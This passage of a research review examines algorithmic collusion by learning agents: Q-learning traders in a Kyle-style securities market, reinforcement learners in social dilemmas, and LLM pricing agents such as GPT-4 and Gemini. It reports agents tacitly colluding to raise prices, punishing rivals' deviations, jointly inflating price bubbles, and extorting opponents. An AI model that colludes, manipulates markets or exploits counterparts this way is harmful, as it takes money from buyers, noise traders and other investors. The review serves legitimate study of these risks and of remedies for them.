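An auctioneer or platform that publishes prices cannot be sure how participants' software will use them. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won could backfire if bidders switch to algorithms that keep a record of recent bids. Those algorithms could learn to take turns winning at low prices, and the published bids would help them detect any bid made out of turn.

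## Trading agents and two opposite effects of noise

In the noisy Cournot market, noise reduced collusion by hiding rivals' outputs and making profits harder to learn from. In a securities market, noisy profits can instead increase collusion. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning traders and found that their profit gains were large when random trading was very light or very heavy, and smaller in between.

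### How informed traders restrain themselves

Their market extends economist Albert Kyle's 1985 model. In each period, traders buy and sell an asset that expires at the end of the period, such as an option on its last day. Its final value is 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Informed speculators, such as hedge funds, know the final value in advance. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash, and their combined order is random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. A third group of investors ignores news about the asset, buying when the price is below 1 and selling when it is above. A market maker sees the total order from speculators and noise traders but cannot tell them apart. It sets the price to limit its inventory and to stay close to the value it infers from that total.

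When there are many investors who ignore news, the price is approximately

p = 1 + (x₁ + x₂ + u)/ξ

where x₁ and x₂ are the orders of two speculators, u is the noise traders' order, and ξ measures how strongly the third group responds to the price. In the main simulations ξ is 500. A speculator that buys x units of an asset worth v earns (v − p)x.

Suppose the asset will be worth 2 and the noise traders happen not to trade. In the one-shot equilibrium, each speculator buys 167 units, which raises the price to 1.67, and each earns 56. If each bought only 125, the price would rise only to 1.50 and each would earn 62.5, which maximizes their combined profit. But if one of them went back to 167, its profit would rise to 69 and the other's would fall to 52. The incentives are the same as in the Cournot duopoly. Colluding speculators trade less on what they know, so prices reflect less of their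 information and other traders lose more to them.

Noise affects the speculators in two ways. The first, signal noise, hides the effect of an order on the price. When one speculator raises its order from 125 to 167, the price rises by about 0.08. This rise is obvious when σ is 0.1, because chance typically moves the price by only 0.0002, but it is hidden when σ is 100, because chance then typically moves the price by 0.2. The second, payoff noise, makes profits vary by chance, and it is greater for larger, more competitive orders. When σ is 100, the standard deviation of profit is 25 on an order of 125 and 33 on an order of 167.

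### Little noise: caution and punishment

Each Q-learner chose among 15 order sizes based on the last price, the last asset value and the current value. It never saw its rival's orders, but it could learn to respond to how far the last price had moved for a given value. With σ at 0.1, two speculators reached a profit gain of about 75 percent, which put their profits about 10 percent above the one-shot level.

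Dou and colleagues explain how the agents learned this behavior. Early in training, rivals choose at random, and aggressive orders earn the most against them. As exploration fades, all the agents trade aggressively, and their estimates of the profit from aggressive orders fall. Occasional exploration then shows that cautious orders earn more after a moderate price move. Cautious trading keeps the next price move moderate too, so the agents return to the same situation and their estimates for cautious orders rise. After a large price move, aggressive orders still have the highest estimates, so the agents go back to trading aggressively, which works as a punishment even though no agent reasons about its rival.

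To test the trained agents, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against them. An order equal to 0.25 percent of a speculator's average order caused no reaction on average. Orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent caused a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period, and a weaker one in the period after. This is the pattern predicted by a trigger strategy, in which agents ignore orders below a threshold and respond with roughly the same force to any order above it. When the researchers forced one agent to trade aggressively for a period, both agents traded aggressively in the next period and both lost money. Removing the last price from the agents' memory reduced the profit gain to zero.

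More noise weakens this mechanism because the price reveals less about how the speculators traded. By σ = 100, the agents ignored both the added noise orders and a rival's forced aggression, but they still earned about as much as before.

### Much noise: bad luck that nobody corrects

Dou and colleagues attribute these profits to an "over-pruning bias", in which agents abandon aggressive orders after bad luck. Suppose that a cautious order always earns 50, while an aggressive one earns 90 or 30 with equal probability, depending on the noise traders. The aggressive order is better on average, at 60. An agent starts with correct estimates of both, cares only about current profit and always picks the order with the higher estimate. Each new profit moves the relevant estimate halfway towards it. Two agents that differ only in their luck might have these experiences:

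| Period | Unlucky agent's profit | Its estimate for the aggressive order | Lucky agent's profit | Its estimate for the aggressive order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45.0 | 90 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 50 (cautious) | 45.0 | 30 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 50 (cautious) | 45.0 | 90 | 71.3 |
| 4 | 50 (cautious) | 45.0 | 30 | 50.6 |
| 5 | 50 (cautious) | 45.0 | 30 | 40.3 |

The unlucky agent switches to the cautious order after one bad result. Its estimate for the aggressive order is now 15 too low and stays there because the agent no longer places that order. The lucky agent's estimate is at first 15 too high, but the agent keeps trading aggressively and soon gets a result that lowers it. Two bad results in a row then make this agent give up the aggressive order as well. Agents therefore correct overestimates as they trade, but keep underestimates until they happen to explore.

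With less noise, the problem disappears. If the aggressive order earned either 70 or 50, its estimate could never fall below 50, and the agent would keep placing it. A lower learning rate also helps. At 0.1 instead of 0.5, the agent would need four bad results in a row at the start to switch. The simulated agents had a learning rate of only 0.01, but they faced a harder problem. With σ at 100, raising an order from 125 to 167 against a cautious rival adds about 7 to average profit, while chance typically changes the profit on the larger order by 33.

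The bias makes agents act as if they were risk-averse. If only one agent had the bias, it would earn less, but when all the speculators trade too cautiously, they all earn more.

Payoff noise had the opposite effect on Hansen, Misra and Pai's sellers, whose prices fell because noise stopped their experiments from lining up. The shocks to their payoffs were equally large at every price, whereas in the securities market the competitive choice is the riskiest, so noise discourages it more than the others.

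### Profits across noise levels and market conditions

As σ rose, the profit gain fell and then rose again. The main mechanism was punishment when σ was at most about 3 and the learning bias when it was about 20 or more. In between, some sessions ended with punishment and others with the learning bias. When σ was 0.1 or 100, each of two speculators earned about 54 per period, compared with roughly 49 in the one-shot equilibrium and 55 in a perfect cartel.

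The source of these profits changed with the noise level. With little noise, nearly all the money came from the investors who ignore news. At a σ of 100, those investors lost 88 per period and noise traders lost 20. At a σ of 250, the same investors gained about 16 and noise traders lost about 125.

Dou and colleagues also varied other features of the market and the learners. The learning-rate results come from the March 2025 version of the paper, where the researchers call the learning rate the "forgetting rate".

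| Change | Profit gain with little noise | Profit gain with much noise |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Falls | Rises |
| More speculators (2 to 9) | Falls from four speculators onwards | Falls |
| Higher discount factor (0.05 to 0.95) | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Higher learning rate | Depends on the exploration rate | Rises |

As in the pricing experiments, patience matters where punishment sustains the profits, whereas an agent can misjudge aggressive orders however patient it is.

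When few investors ignored news (ξ of 5), only the learning bias appeared, whether σ was 0.1 or 100. In that case the market maker bases the price mainly on what it infers about the asset's value, as in Kyle's original model. Speculators have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing their information, and noise dominates the price even when σ is small. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, prove a related result: if noise trading doubles in Kyle's market, equilibrium orders also double, so prices reveal as much about those orders as before. Reducing noise trading would therefore not help speculators in such a market monitor each other.

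Sessions took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train such software in simulated markets before using it. But a fund would then need to simulate its rivals' software too, and in the pricing experiments, trained agents lost much of their profit gain when they met new partners.

### Market makers with noisy feedback

Payoff noise can also raise the profits of the firms that set prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) let memoryless Q-learning market makers compete to trade a risky asset with clients. The market makers learned to allow for adverse selection, the risk of trading with clients who know more about the asset. But they also charged a markup over the competitive price, which was larger when profits were a noisier guide to how good a price was.

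Other things equal, markups were higher when clients had no private information, although the one-shot equilibrium predicts no such increase. Colliard and colleagues attribute this to weaker learning when profits are more uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, they found that markups fell as the number of market makers rose, as speculators' profits did in the other simulations.

An exchange could also look for an asymmetry in the agents' spread, the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell. The spread responded more to an increase in adverse selection than to a decrease.

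### Other algorithms in the same kind of market

Tran and Yu tested whether trading agents punish aggressive rivals. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to trade more aggressively for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random draws, so any difference came from the forced trade.

At a moderate noise level, Q-learners moved 86 percent of the way from one-shot to cartel trading. When one agent was forced to deviate, it gained 23 percent of a period's one-shot profit, and its rivals did not react. Agents that gave no weight to the future traded even more cautiously, so fear of punishment cannot explain the restraint. The bias toward caution disappeared when agents used counterfactual feedback, because they kept re-evaluating aggressive orders after a bad day.

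These results support the account of the learning bias, but the evidence that punishment deters deviation is weaker. At low noise, rivals traded more aggressively after the forced trade, but not enough to make that trade unprofitable. By contrast, Dou and colleagues found that their low-noise agents were close to a Nash equilibrium and that no small deviation was profitable. It is therefore as unclear in trading as in pricing whether learned punishments deter deviation.

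Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning, with each model trading against copies of itself. One learned to place an order equal to the asset value given in its prompt. At the noise level used, this rule earned 15 percent more than the one-shot equilibrium, about as much as a cartel. But the model's orders did not depend on its rival's, and it placed the same orders when it traded alone. With half as much noise, the same rule would have been much more aggressive than the one-shot equilibrium. The same behavior can therefore look collusive or competitive depending on the amount of noise.

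More advanced learners may still differ from tabular Q-learners. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) used deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. Its traders behaved broadly like fully informed, rational ones, though in some settings the magnitudes were smaller.

### Whether a shared mistake is collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) criticizes the word "collusion" in the title of the study by Dou and colleagues. Brown argues that colluding means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, and that the study rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This objection applies to both mechanisms. It would also exclude all tacit collusion, which by definition needs no agreement.

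Tran and Yu make a narrower objection. They count an outcome as collusive only if rivals' reactions make departing from it unprofitable. By this standard, and by Harrington's, the high-noise speculators earn supracompetitive profits without colluding.

Dou and colleagues define collusion more broadly. They require that agents earn more than in the one-shot equilibrium, and that each could gain for a period, at the others' expense, by departing from its strategy. They acknowledge that the learning bias may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition, but argue that it is as robust as the price-trigger mechanism and has largely the same effects on profits, how easily others can trade, and how accurately prices reflect value. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, likewise argues that regulators need to know how interactions among algorithms affect market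 outcomes.

The reply is a good reason to worry about both mechanisms, but a weaker reason to give them the same name. Dou and colleagues' definition would cover any group of traders who happen to profit from the same mistake, and a regulator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. They warn that limiting the memory or complexity of trading software might prevent punishment but make the learning bias worse. Counterfactual feedback, which removes the bias, would not necessarily stop agents from punishing each other.

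A shared mistake may also be less stable than a threat, because when nobody punishes aggressive trading, the first firm to correct its estimates gains until the others catch up. In the March 2025 version, Dou and colleagues argue that speculators would avoid superior algorithms, because rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. But this is another social dilemma, in which each firm has a reason to upgrade even if all would end up earning less. The mistake is more likely to last if firms rely on the same supplier. All the speculators in the main simulations used the same algorithm with the same settings, which the researchers consider helpful but not essential. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents with similar training data or the same underlying model may share their errors.

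However, upgrading might not make the market competitive. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a follow-up by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, the speculators can plan ahead. They learn to inflate price bubbles together and profit from them without communicating, using rules that respond to past prices.

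## Cooperation among reinforcement learners under errors and partial observation

In settings other than markets, such as farms sharing a well, researchers usually want agents to cooperate and look for ways to achieve this. They have examined some kinds of noise that market studies mostly leave out.

### Recovering from a mistake

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the simplest social dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Under the strategy "tit-for-tat", a player cooperates at first and then copies its partner's last move. Under "win-stay, lose-shift", also called Pavlov, a player repeats its own last move if its partner cooperated and switches if its partner defected. It therefore cooperates whenever both made the same move in the previous round. Suppose that player A defects by mistake in round 2:

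| Round | Two tit-for-tat players (A / B) | Two win-stay, lose-shift players (A / B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates / cooperates | Cooperates / cooperates |
| 2 | Defects by mistake / cooperates | Defects by mistake / cooperates |
| 3 | Cooperates / defects | Defects / defects |
| 4 | Defects / cooperates | Cooperates / cooperates |
| 5 | Cooperates / defects | Cooperates / cooperates |

The tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another action error interrupts them. That error is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. If each move goes wrong with probability e, the long-run share x of cooperative moves satisfies

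x = (1 − e)x + e(1 − x)

so x is one half however small e is. Rarer errors only delay the decline.

Two win-stay, lose-shift players always plan the same move as each other. Their moves differ only when exactly one of them errs, which has probability m = 2e(1 − e), and in the next round both plan to defect. The share of cooperative moves is therefore

x = (1 − m)(1 − e) + me

or about 97 percent at an error rate of 1 percent, and 86 percent at 5 percent. Signal noise does the same damage as action errors under both strategies, because a player that misreads its partner's last move plans the opposite of what it should.

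Generosity is one way to repair tit-for-tat. If each player ignores a third of its partner's defections, cooperation at a 1 percent error rate rises from 50 to 97 percent, but if a player always defects, its partner still cooperates in a third of rounds. Another way is contrition, where a player that defected by mistake accepts the retaliation without retaliating in turn. In the table, A would cooperate in round 4 and the feud would end. This works only if the player knows that it made a mistake. If B misreads a cooperative move as a defection, B thinks its retaliation is deserved and A does not, so signal noise can still start a feud.

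Researchers disagreed about which strategy copes best with errors. Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* that win-stay, lose-shift succeeded in evolutionary simulations with many competing strategies. Wu and Axelrod (1995) found in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that it was not robust. In their tournaments and simulations, generous tit-for-tat did very well against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrite tit-for-tat did even better against players that had. One weakness of win-stay, lose-shift is that it cooperates every second round with a partner that always defects. How well a strategy copes with errors therefore depends on which strategies it meets.

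### Strategies that learners can keep

Learning agents cannot settle on tit-for-tat. Against a tit-for-tat partner, a patient learner does best by always cooperating and an impatient one by always defecting, so neither has a reason to play tit-for-tat itself. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied two agents that remember both moves from the previous round and learn by a method close to Q-learning. With little exploration, these agents can settle on only three strategies: always defecting, win-stay-lose-shift, and a form of "grim trigger" that cooperates only after a round in which both cooperated.

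Exploration prevents agents that play grim trigger from sustaining cooperation. With an exploration rate ε of 1 percent, each agent makes an unplanned move in 0.5 percent of rounds, since half of its random moves match its plan. One unplanned defection by either agent ends cooperation, and only two unplanned acts of cooperation in the same round restore it, so two such agents would both cooperate in only 0.25 percent of rounds.

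Win-stay, lose-shift survives exploration if the agents are patient enough. In one of the games that Barfuss and Meylahn studied, each agent earns 1 when both cooperate and 0 when both defect, while a lone defector earns 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.2. A defector gains 0.5 at once but forgoes 1 in the next round, when both defect, so without exploration the strategy needs a discount factor δ above 0.5. According to their formula, this threshold rises to about 0.60 when the exploration rate ε is 0.1 and to 0.73 when it is 0.2. Above an ε of about 0.33, even the most patient agents can't sustain the strategy, because unplanned moves interrupt cooperation too often for it to be worth protecting.

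### Noise in learning and the way out of defection

Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every level of patience and exploration, so agents also need a way to avoid or leave it. Barfuss and Meylahn first removed chance from the learning process by having each agent update its estimates with exact averages, as if it had seen infinitely many rounds. Agents that started from random estimates then learned win-stay, lose-shift in at most 40 to 50 percent of cases, and only when the learning rate and the exploration rate were both below about 0.1.

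The researchers then let the agents play a finite batch of rounds before each update. The agents still saw every move exactly and their payoffs contained no random shocks, but each batch gave only a rough estimate of what each action was worth. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, a learning rate of 0.3, ε of 0.1 and δ of 0.99, the share of pairs playing win-stay, lose-shift rose above 80 percent. The other two strategies spread at first, then declined. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest, but did not prove, that random errors in the estimates dislodge agents from those two strategies more easily than from win-stay, lose-shift.

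The result held for many settings with batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds. Cooperation was low at ε = 0.3, and learning was slow at ε = 0.03. With learning and exploration rates of 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds produced high cooperation quickly. Agents that updated after every round also learned to cooperate, but took about a million rounds instead of about 100,000.

Learning noise can also move agents out of cooperation. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the stag hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. Smaller batches made the agents' estimates noisier, and the agents moved between the equilibria more often in both directions. When exploration is rare, agents spend more time cooperating if cooperation is the better choice against a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect. If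 defection is the better choice, the same noise should favour defection. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) found that sampling noise kept a different kind of learner cycling between cooperation and defection.

Noise in agents' estimates helps cooperation when agents can leave defection more easily than they can leave cooperation. Action errors harm cooperation more directly, because they interrupt it and agents must be more patient to sustain it. However, agents need some exploration to discover cooperation at all. Payoff noise would also make estimates less accurate, but Barfuss and Meylahn did not test whether it has the same benefit.

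Agents can also stop defecting when their estimates contain no random errors. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) describes a stage in which both agents cooperate after mutual defection but defect after mutual cooperation. As they alternate between the two, their estimated value of defecting after mutual cooperation falls until cooperating looks better, and both then play win-stay, lose-shift. The proof requires several conditions, and in simulations, violating any one of three of them kept agents from reaching that strategy.

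### Uncertainty about the game itself

Agents may also be unsure how much they would gain by defecting. *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021) describes two learners who play either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt each round, with equal probability. Each learner gets a noisy reading of which game it is and remembers nothing of earlier rounds, so it cannot punish its partner.

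With accurate readings of which game they are playing, the learners defect in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperate in the stag hunt. A little noise lowers their payoffs, because they sometimes mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and defect. Above a critical noise level, however, cooperating regardless of the reading becomes a stable outcome, and both learners earn more than they did with accurate readings.

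A numerical example shows why. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays each agent 5 in either game, and that defecting against a cooperator pays 7 in the prisoner's dilemma but only 1 in the stag hunt. If readings are wrong with probability ν, an agent that reads "prisoner's dilemma" expects to earn

7(1 − ν) + 1ν = 7 − 6ν

by defecting against a partner that always cooperates. This is less than 5 once ν exceeds one third. Noise then protects cooperation for the same reason that a poor demand forecast can protect a cartel: agents cannot tell when defecting pays.

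The benefit requires both agents to be uncertain. When Barfuss and Mann added heavy noise to only one agent's readings, that agent learned to always cooperate, while the informed one defected in every prisoner's dilemma. If a lone cooperator in the example's prisoner's dilemma lost 2, the informed agent would earn 6 on average and the uninformed one 1.5.

Uncertainty about incentives did only harm in an experiment by Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*. Ten deep Q-learners played a version of Banchio and Mantegazza's common-pool game in pairs, with four coins each to keep or contribute and a growth factor f. Training covered values of f from 0.5 to 3.5. In the noisy condition, the agents saw f with an error whose standard deviation was 2, so large that they could easily mistake the worst game for the best. Some agents also saw whether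 their partner had a good reputation, which an agent mostly earned by cooperating with good partners and defecting against bad ones. The shares of cooperative choices were:

| Factor f | f seen exactly | f seen with noise | f seen with noise, reputation visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The fall at f = 3.5 is the clearest evidence of harm, because contributing there earns an agent more whatever its partner does. At f = 1.5, an agent earns more in a single round by keeping its coins, and tabular Q-learners without reputations learned to keep them. Orzan and colleagues suggest that the deep learners' high cooperation at f = 1.5 may partly have carried over from games with larger f.

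The two studies probably reach different results because they use different games. In the pool, contributing changes an agent's own payoff by 2f − 4, regardless of what its partner does. This averages zero over the training range, so an agent that cannot read f has no clear reason to contribute. In the stag hunt, Barfuss and Mann's agents gain from cooperating only if their partner cooperates too, which is why noise could make cooperation self-sustaining.

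### Reputations, neighbours and partial views

Reputations let agents monitor partners they have never met. Geng and colleagues analyse a game in which cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. If partners see an agent's reputation with probability q, and it reflects only the agent's last action, the strategy of cooperating with all but those seen to have a bad reputation is stable when

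δq > c/b

If b is three times c, agents need a discount factor δ above one third to sustain cooperation when reputations are always visible, and above two thirds when they are visible half the time. If partners see reputations a third of the time or less, no δ is high enough. Among sellers who punished a price cut forever, patience could make up for almost any weakness in detection. Patience helps less here because an agent that defects loses at most one partner's cooperation before its next action gives it a new reputation.

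Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) found in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* that agents who can see each other's reputations still have to coordinate on how to respond to them. Cooperation reached at least 90 percent when 5 percent of the population followed a fixed rule and the learners received an internal reward based on how well they would do against themselves.

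Observing a shared resource can replace information about other agents. In another of Geng and colleagues' games, cooperation is worth more while the resource is healthy. Any defection degrades it, and only joint cooperation restores it. If cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3 in the healthy state and 1.5 in the degraded one, always cooperating is stable for δ above two thirds, even though the agents see only the state of the resource. Two farmers could cooperate this way by watching the water table. A drought would resemble a false alarm, since the water table would fall without either farmer overpumping, but they would keep cooperating instead of retaliating by pumping more.

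In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and let each see how many of its neighbours had cooperated. Cooperation was highest when each agent had about three neighbours. Agents with one neighbour defected almost permanently, while those with twelve changed their move in 14 percent of rounds without settling on a strategy. Ku and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But each neighbour was also a partner in the game, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more information from that of more partners.

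Deep reinforcement learners can play richer games, such as *Clean Up*, in which five agents earn points by eating apples that stop growing unless somebody cleans a river. Cleaning earns no points, and selfish learners rarely do it. Researchers often fix this by making each agent's reward depend on what the others earn, but an agent can seldom see others' rewards outside a simulation. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, instead let each agent estimate what it would have earned in another's place. During training, each agent received the others' observations and actions, but not their rewards.

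One version penalised an agent for doing better or worse than the others, counting forecast future earnings in the comparison. When agents saw the whole map, they divided both the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They also produced more than agents that applied a similar penalty to the others' true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues think that true rewards misled those agents, because an agent that had just eaten an apple seemed far ahead of a cleaner for whom apples were about to grow.

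When each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window around itself, this version collapsed. The reward estimates were as accurate as before, but the forecasts of the agents' positions were wrong, so the agents reacted to inequalities that did not exist. A version that credited an agent's actions with the others' estimated gains, without comparing who was ahead, maintained its production. As with false alarms in a cartel, the harm depended on how strongly agents reacted to a mistaken signal. Sellers would not normally have the concern for others that the designers built into these agents.

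Partial views also make it hard to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied agents that all use one neural network. Four cooperating neighbours may indicate stable cooperation early in training but only a chance event later, after most agents have started defecting. When agents also received the current exploration level and training progress, cooperation lasted longer but still broke down in many settings.

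### Influencing how an opponent learns

An agent can also try to influence what its opponent learns, which is called opponent shaping. Early methods needed information that a competitor would rarely have. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) reviews these methods. LOLA (2018) calculates how an agent's actions will change its opponent's next update, but researchers had shown it to work only with full access to the opponent's parameters or detailed information about its updates. M-FOS (2022) does not need this access, but it trains against opponents that it can repeatedly reset to their starting point.

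Advantage Alignment, a more recent method, needs neither. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes how it changes the score that an agent gives each action. The added term is proportional to

(how much better than expected the agent has recently done) × (how much better than expected the action is for the opponent)

The agent favours actions that help its opponent after a good run and actions that hurt its opponent after a bad one. The method works with partial observation and more than two agents, but the agent needs some estimate of its opponent's payoffs to tell which actions help or hurt. Payoff noise could also mislead the agent into punishing its opponent for bad luck.

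*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does not need to see its opponent's rewards. The agent sees the state of the game, both players' actions and its own reward. It predicts how its opponent will respond to each action and values the result as if the two had swapped places. Adding that value to its own produces a cooperative policy, and subtracting it produces a hostile one. The agent chooses between these policies by keeping a running score of the opponent's cooperation, much as some laboratory subjects did under private monitoring. One such agent could induce cooperation in ordinary learners that would otherwise have defected. The method is limited to two players, where an agent always knows who defected.

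Shaping requires an agent to follow how its opponent changes from one episode to the next, so more detailed observations of a single episode are not enough. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) gave ordinary learners some of the extra information that a shaping agent receives, but reset it after every episode. These learners did not reliably steer their opponents.

### Cooperation from not knowing the opponent

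Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained a similar effect without a special shaping method. Their agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma and could base each move on everything that had happened in the episode. Each agent played half its episodes against another learner and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random, without being told which kind of opponent it faced.

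Agents trained in this way learned to cooperate under both learning algorithms tested. When the researchers identified the opponent at the start, or trained agents only against another learner, both algorithms led to mutual defection. The agents saw every move exactly in all three cases, so uncertainty about the opponent's strategy, rather than signal noise, helped them cooperate.

Weis and colleagues traced the mechanism in separate experiments. An agent trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out its opponent's strategy during an episode and adapt to it. This made the agent exploitable. A new learner trained against a frozen copy of the agent learned to extort it by cooperating just enough that the copy's best response was to keep cooperating, while the learner kept the larger share of the gains. When two extorting agents then trained against each other, each made the other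 more cooperative.

An agent that already knows its opponent has less reason to adapt during play, so the opponent has little opportunity to influence it. Sellers that train pricing software against varied simulated rivals might create similar conditions, although Weis and colleagues did not test a market. They also did not add signal noise or action errors, which could make an opponent's strategy harder to recognise and attempted extortion harder to distinguish from chance.

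## Language-model agents and what their prompts show them

The agents that Weis and colleagues trained needed many episodes to learn to infer an opponent's strategy from the record of play. A large language model can attempt this without training in the game, because its training text included accounts of price wars and textbook chapters on oligopoly. A firm can give the model a list of past prices and profits and ask for the next price, so the firm chooses what the agent observes.

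### From a written history to a price

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) prints a typical set of instructions. Before every round, the model receives a fixed message telling it to manage one firm's price and maximise long-run profit. The message gives the cost per unit, the allowed prices and the number of firms, but not the demand function. A second message contains a table of the last 20 rounds, with every firm's price and the model's own sales and profit, and two short notes the model wrote in the previous round, a plan and an insight. The model replies with a price and two new notes. A program then works out each firm's sales, adds a row to the table and starts the next round.

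The model's parameters stay fixed, so it carries nothing from one round to the next except the text in its prompt. Deleting the rivals' prices from the table is therefore enough to remove them from both its view and its memory. Experimenters can also set an agent's patience by instructing it in the prompt to care about long-run profit or only about the current round.

These agents vary their choices without an exploration rate, because the model draws each reply at random from the likely ones. A "temperature" setting controls how much the replies vary. In the persistent-partners experiment, Arslan and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.7 because four copies of one model otherwise made identical moves.

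Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer introduced this design in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They put GPT-4 agents into the logit market of the 2020 baseline for 300 periods, and the agents soon reached supracompetitive prices without communicating. Small changes in the prompt's wording affected how high prices went. The agents often expressed concern about price wars in their notes. Each agent's price also moved with its rival's previous price, which the researchers interpreted as reward and punishment.

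Keppo and colleagues report that prices also stayed high when demand was random. Because agents in this design see each other's prices, the test is closer to the demand shocks in the 2020 baseline than to Green and Porter's market.

### One agent without its rival's prices

Keppo and colleagues gave two agents different amounts of data. They used the same logit market and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters. Each condition had ten runs. A run ended when the two prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

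Two patient agents that saw each other's past prices settled at an average of 1.80, which is 22 percent above the one-shot Nash price. They took about 195 rounds to get there, whereas the Q-learners in the 2020 baseline needed at least 400,000 periods. When only one of the agents saw its rival's prices, the average was 1.58, or 7 percent above the Nash price. If both agents had charged exactly these averages, their profit gain would have fallen from about 91 percent to about 36 percent.

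Keppo and colleagues tested unequal access to data but ran no condition in which neither agent saw the other's prices, so the 7 percent figure does not show what would happen if a platform hid prices from everyone.

One run illustrates how unequal access lowered prices. The uninformed agent settled on 1.60 early and stayed there. The informed agent tried 1.65, got no response, and then moved to 1.55, just below its rival's price. This undercutting appears to fit the detection formula, which gives the informed agent more incentive to cheat because its rival is unlikely to notice. But the formula describes how collusion ends, and these two agents had never reached a high price from which to cheat. According to its notes, the uninformed agent kept its price unchanged out of caution because it had no data on its rival, so unequal access may have stopped collusion from starting.

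A smaller check used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition. Prices were 57 percent above the Nash level when both agents saw the data and 42 percent above it when only one did. These results are hard to interpret because the first figure corresponds to a price of 2.31, far above the joint-monopoly price of 1.93. Two sellers charging 2.31 would lose so many customers that their profit gain would be only about 14 percent, compared with about 83 percent at 2.09, the average price with unequal access. Withholding data from one agent lowered prices for buyers, but it probably also brought the sellers closer to their most profitable price.

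Keppo and colleagues also varied the agents' patience and number. Pairing a patient agent with one told to care only about the current round reduced the price increase from 22 to 10 percent. With three, four and five patient agents, prices were 36, 11 and 3 percent above 1.47, and the five-agent markets never settled. But 1.47 is the Nash price for two sellers. In the same market, the Nash price is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so prices were about 46, 23 and 15 percent above it. The three agents charged 2.00, the joint-monopoly price for three sellers. Adding sellers beyond three did weaken collusion, but by less than the published percentages suggest.

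### Raw histories, summaries and hidden prices

Bichler and colleagues tested the condition that Keppo and colleagues left out. In October 2026 they reported experiments in which two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview competed in the logit market for 300 periods. The standard prompt listed both prices, the agent's sales and its profit for each of the last 100 periods. The researchers then changed parts of the prompt for both agents and ran each version five times.

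In one version they removed the rival's prices. In another they replaced the period-by-period list with a summary that had one row for each price the agent had charged. Each row gave how many times the agent had charged that price, its average sales and profit at that price, and the rival's average price in those periods. The table shows results for the last 100 periods. The price index is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the joint-monopoly price, and the profit gains are calculated from the profits that Bichler and colleagues report.

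| History in the prompt | Rival's prices | Price index | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | Shown | 0.97 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Every period | Hidden | 0.56 | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Summary | Shown | 0.53 | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| Summary | Hidden | 0.31 | 1.61 | 0.41 |

No other single change lowered prices nearly as much. The summary lowered them more reliably, with all five runs ending below the standard prompt's range of 0.92 to 1.01. With hidden prices, the runs ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, so at least one pair priced almost as high as agents that saw everything. The averages are rough estimates because there were only five runs.

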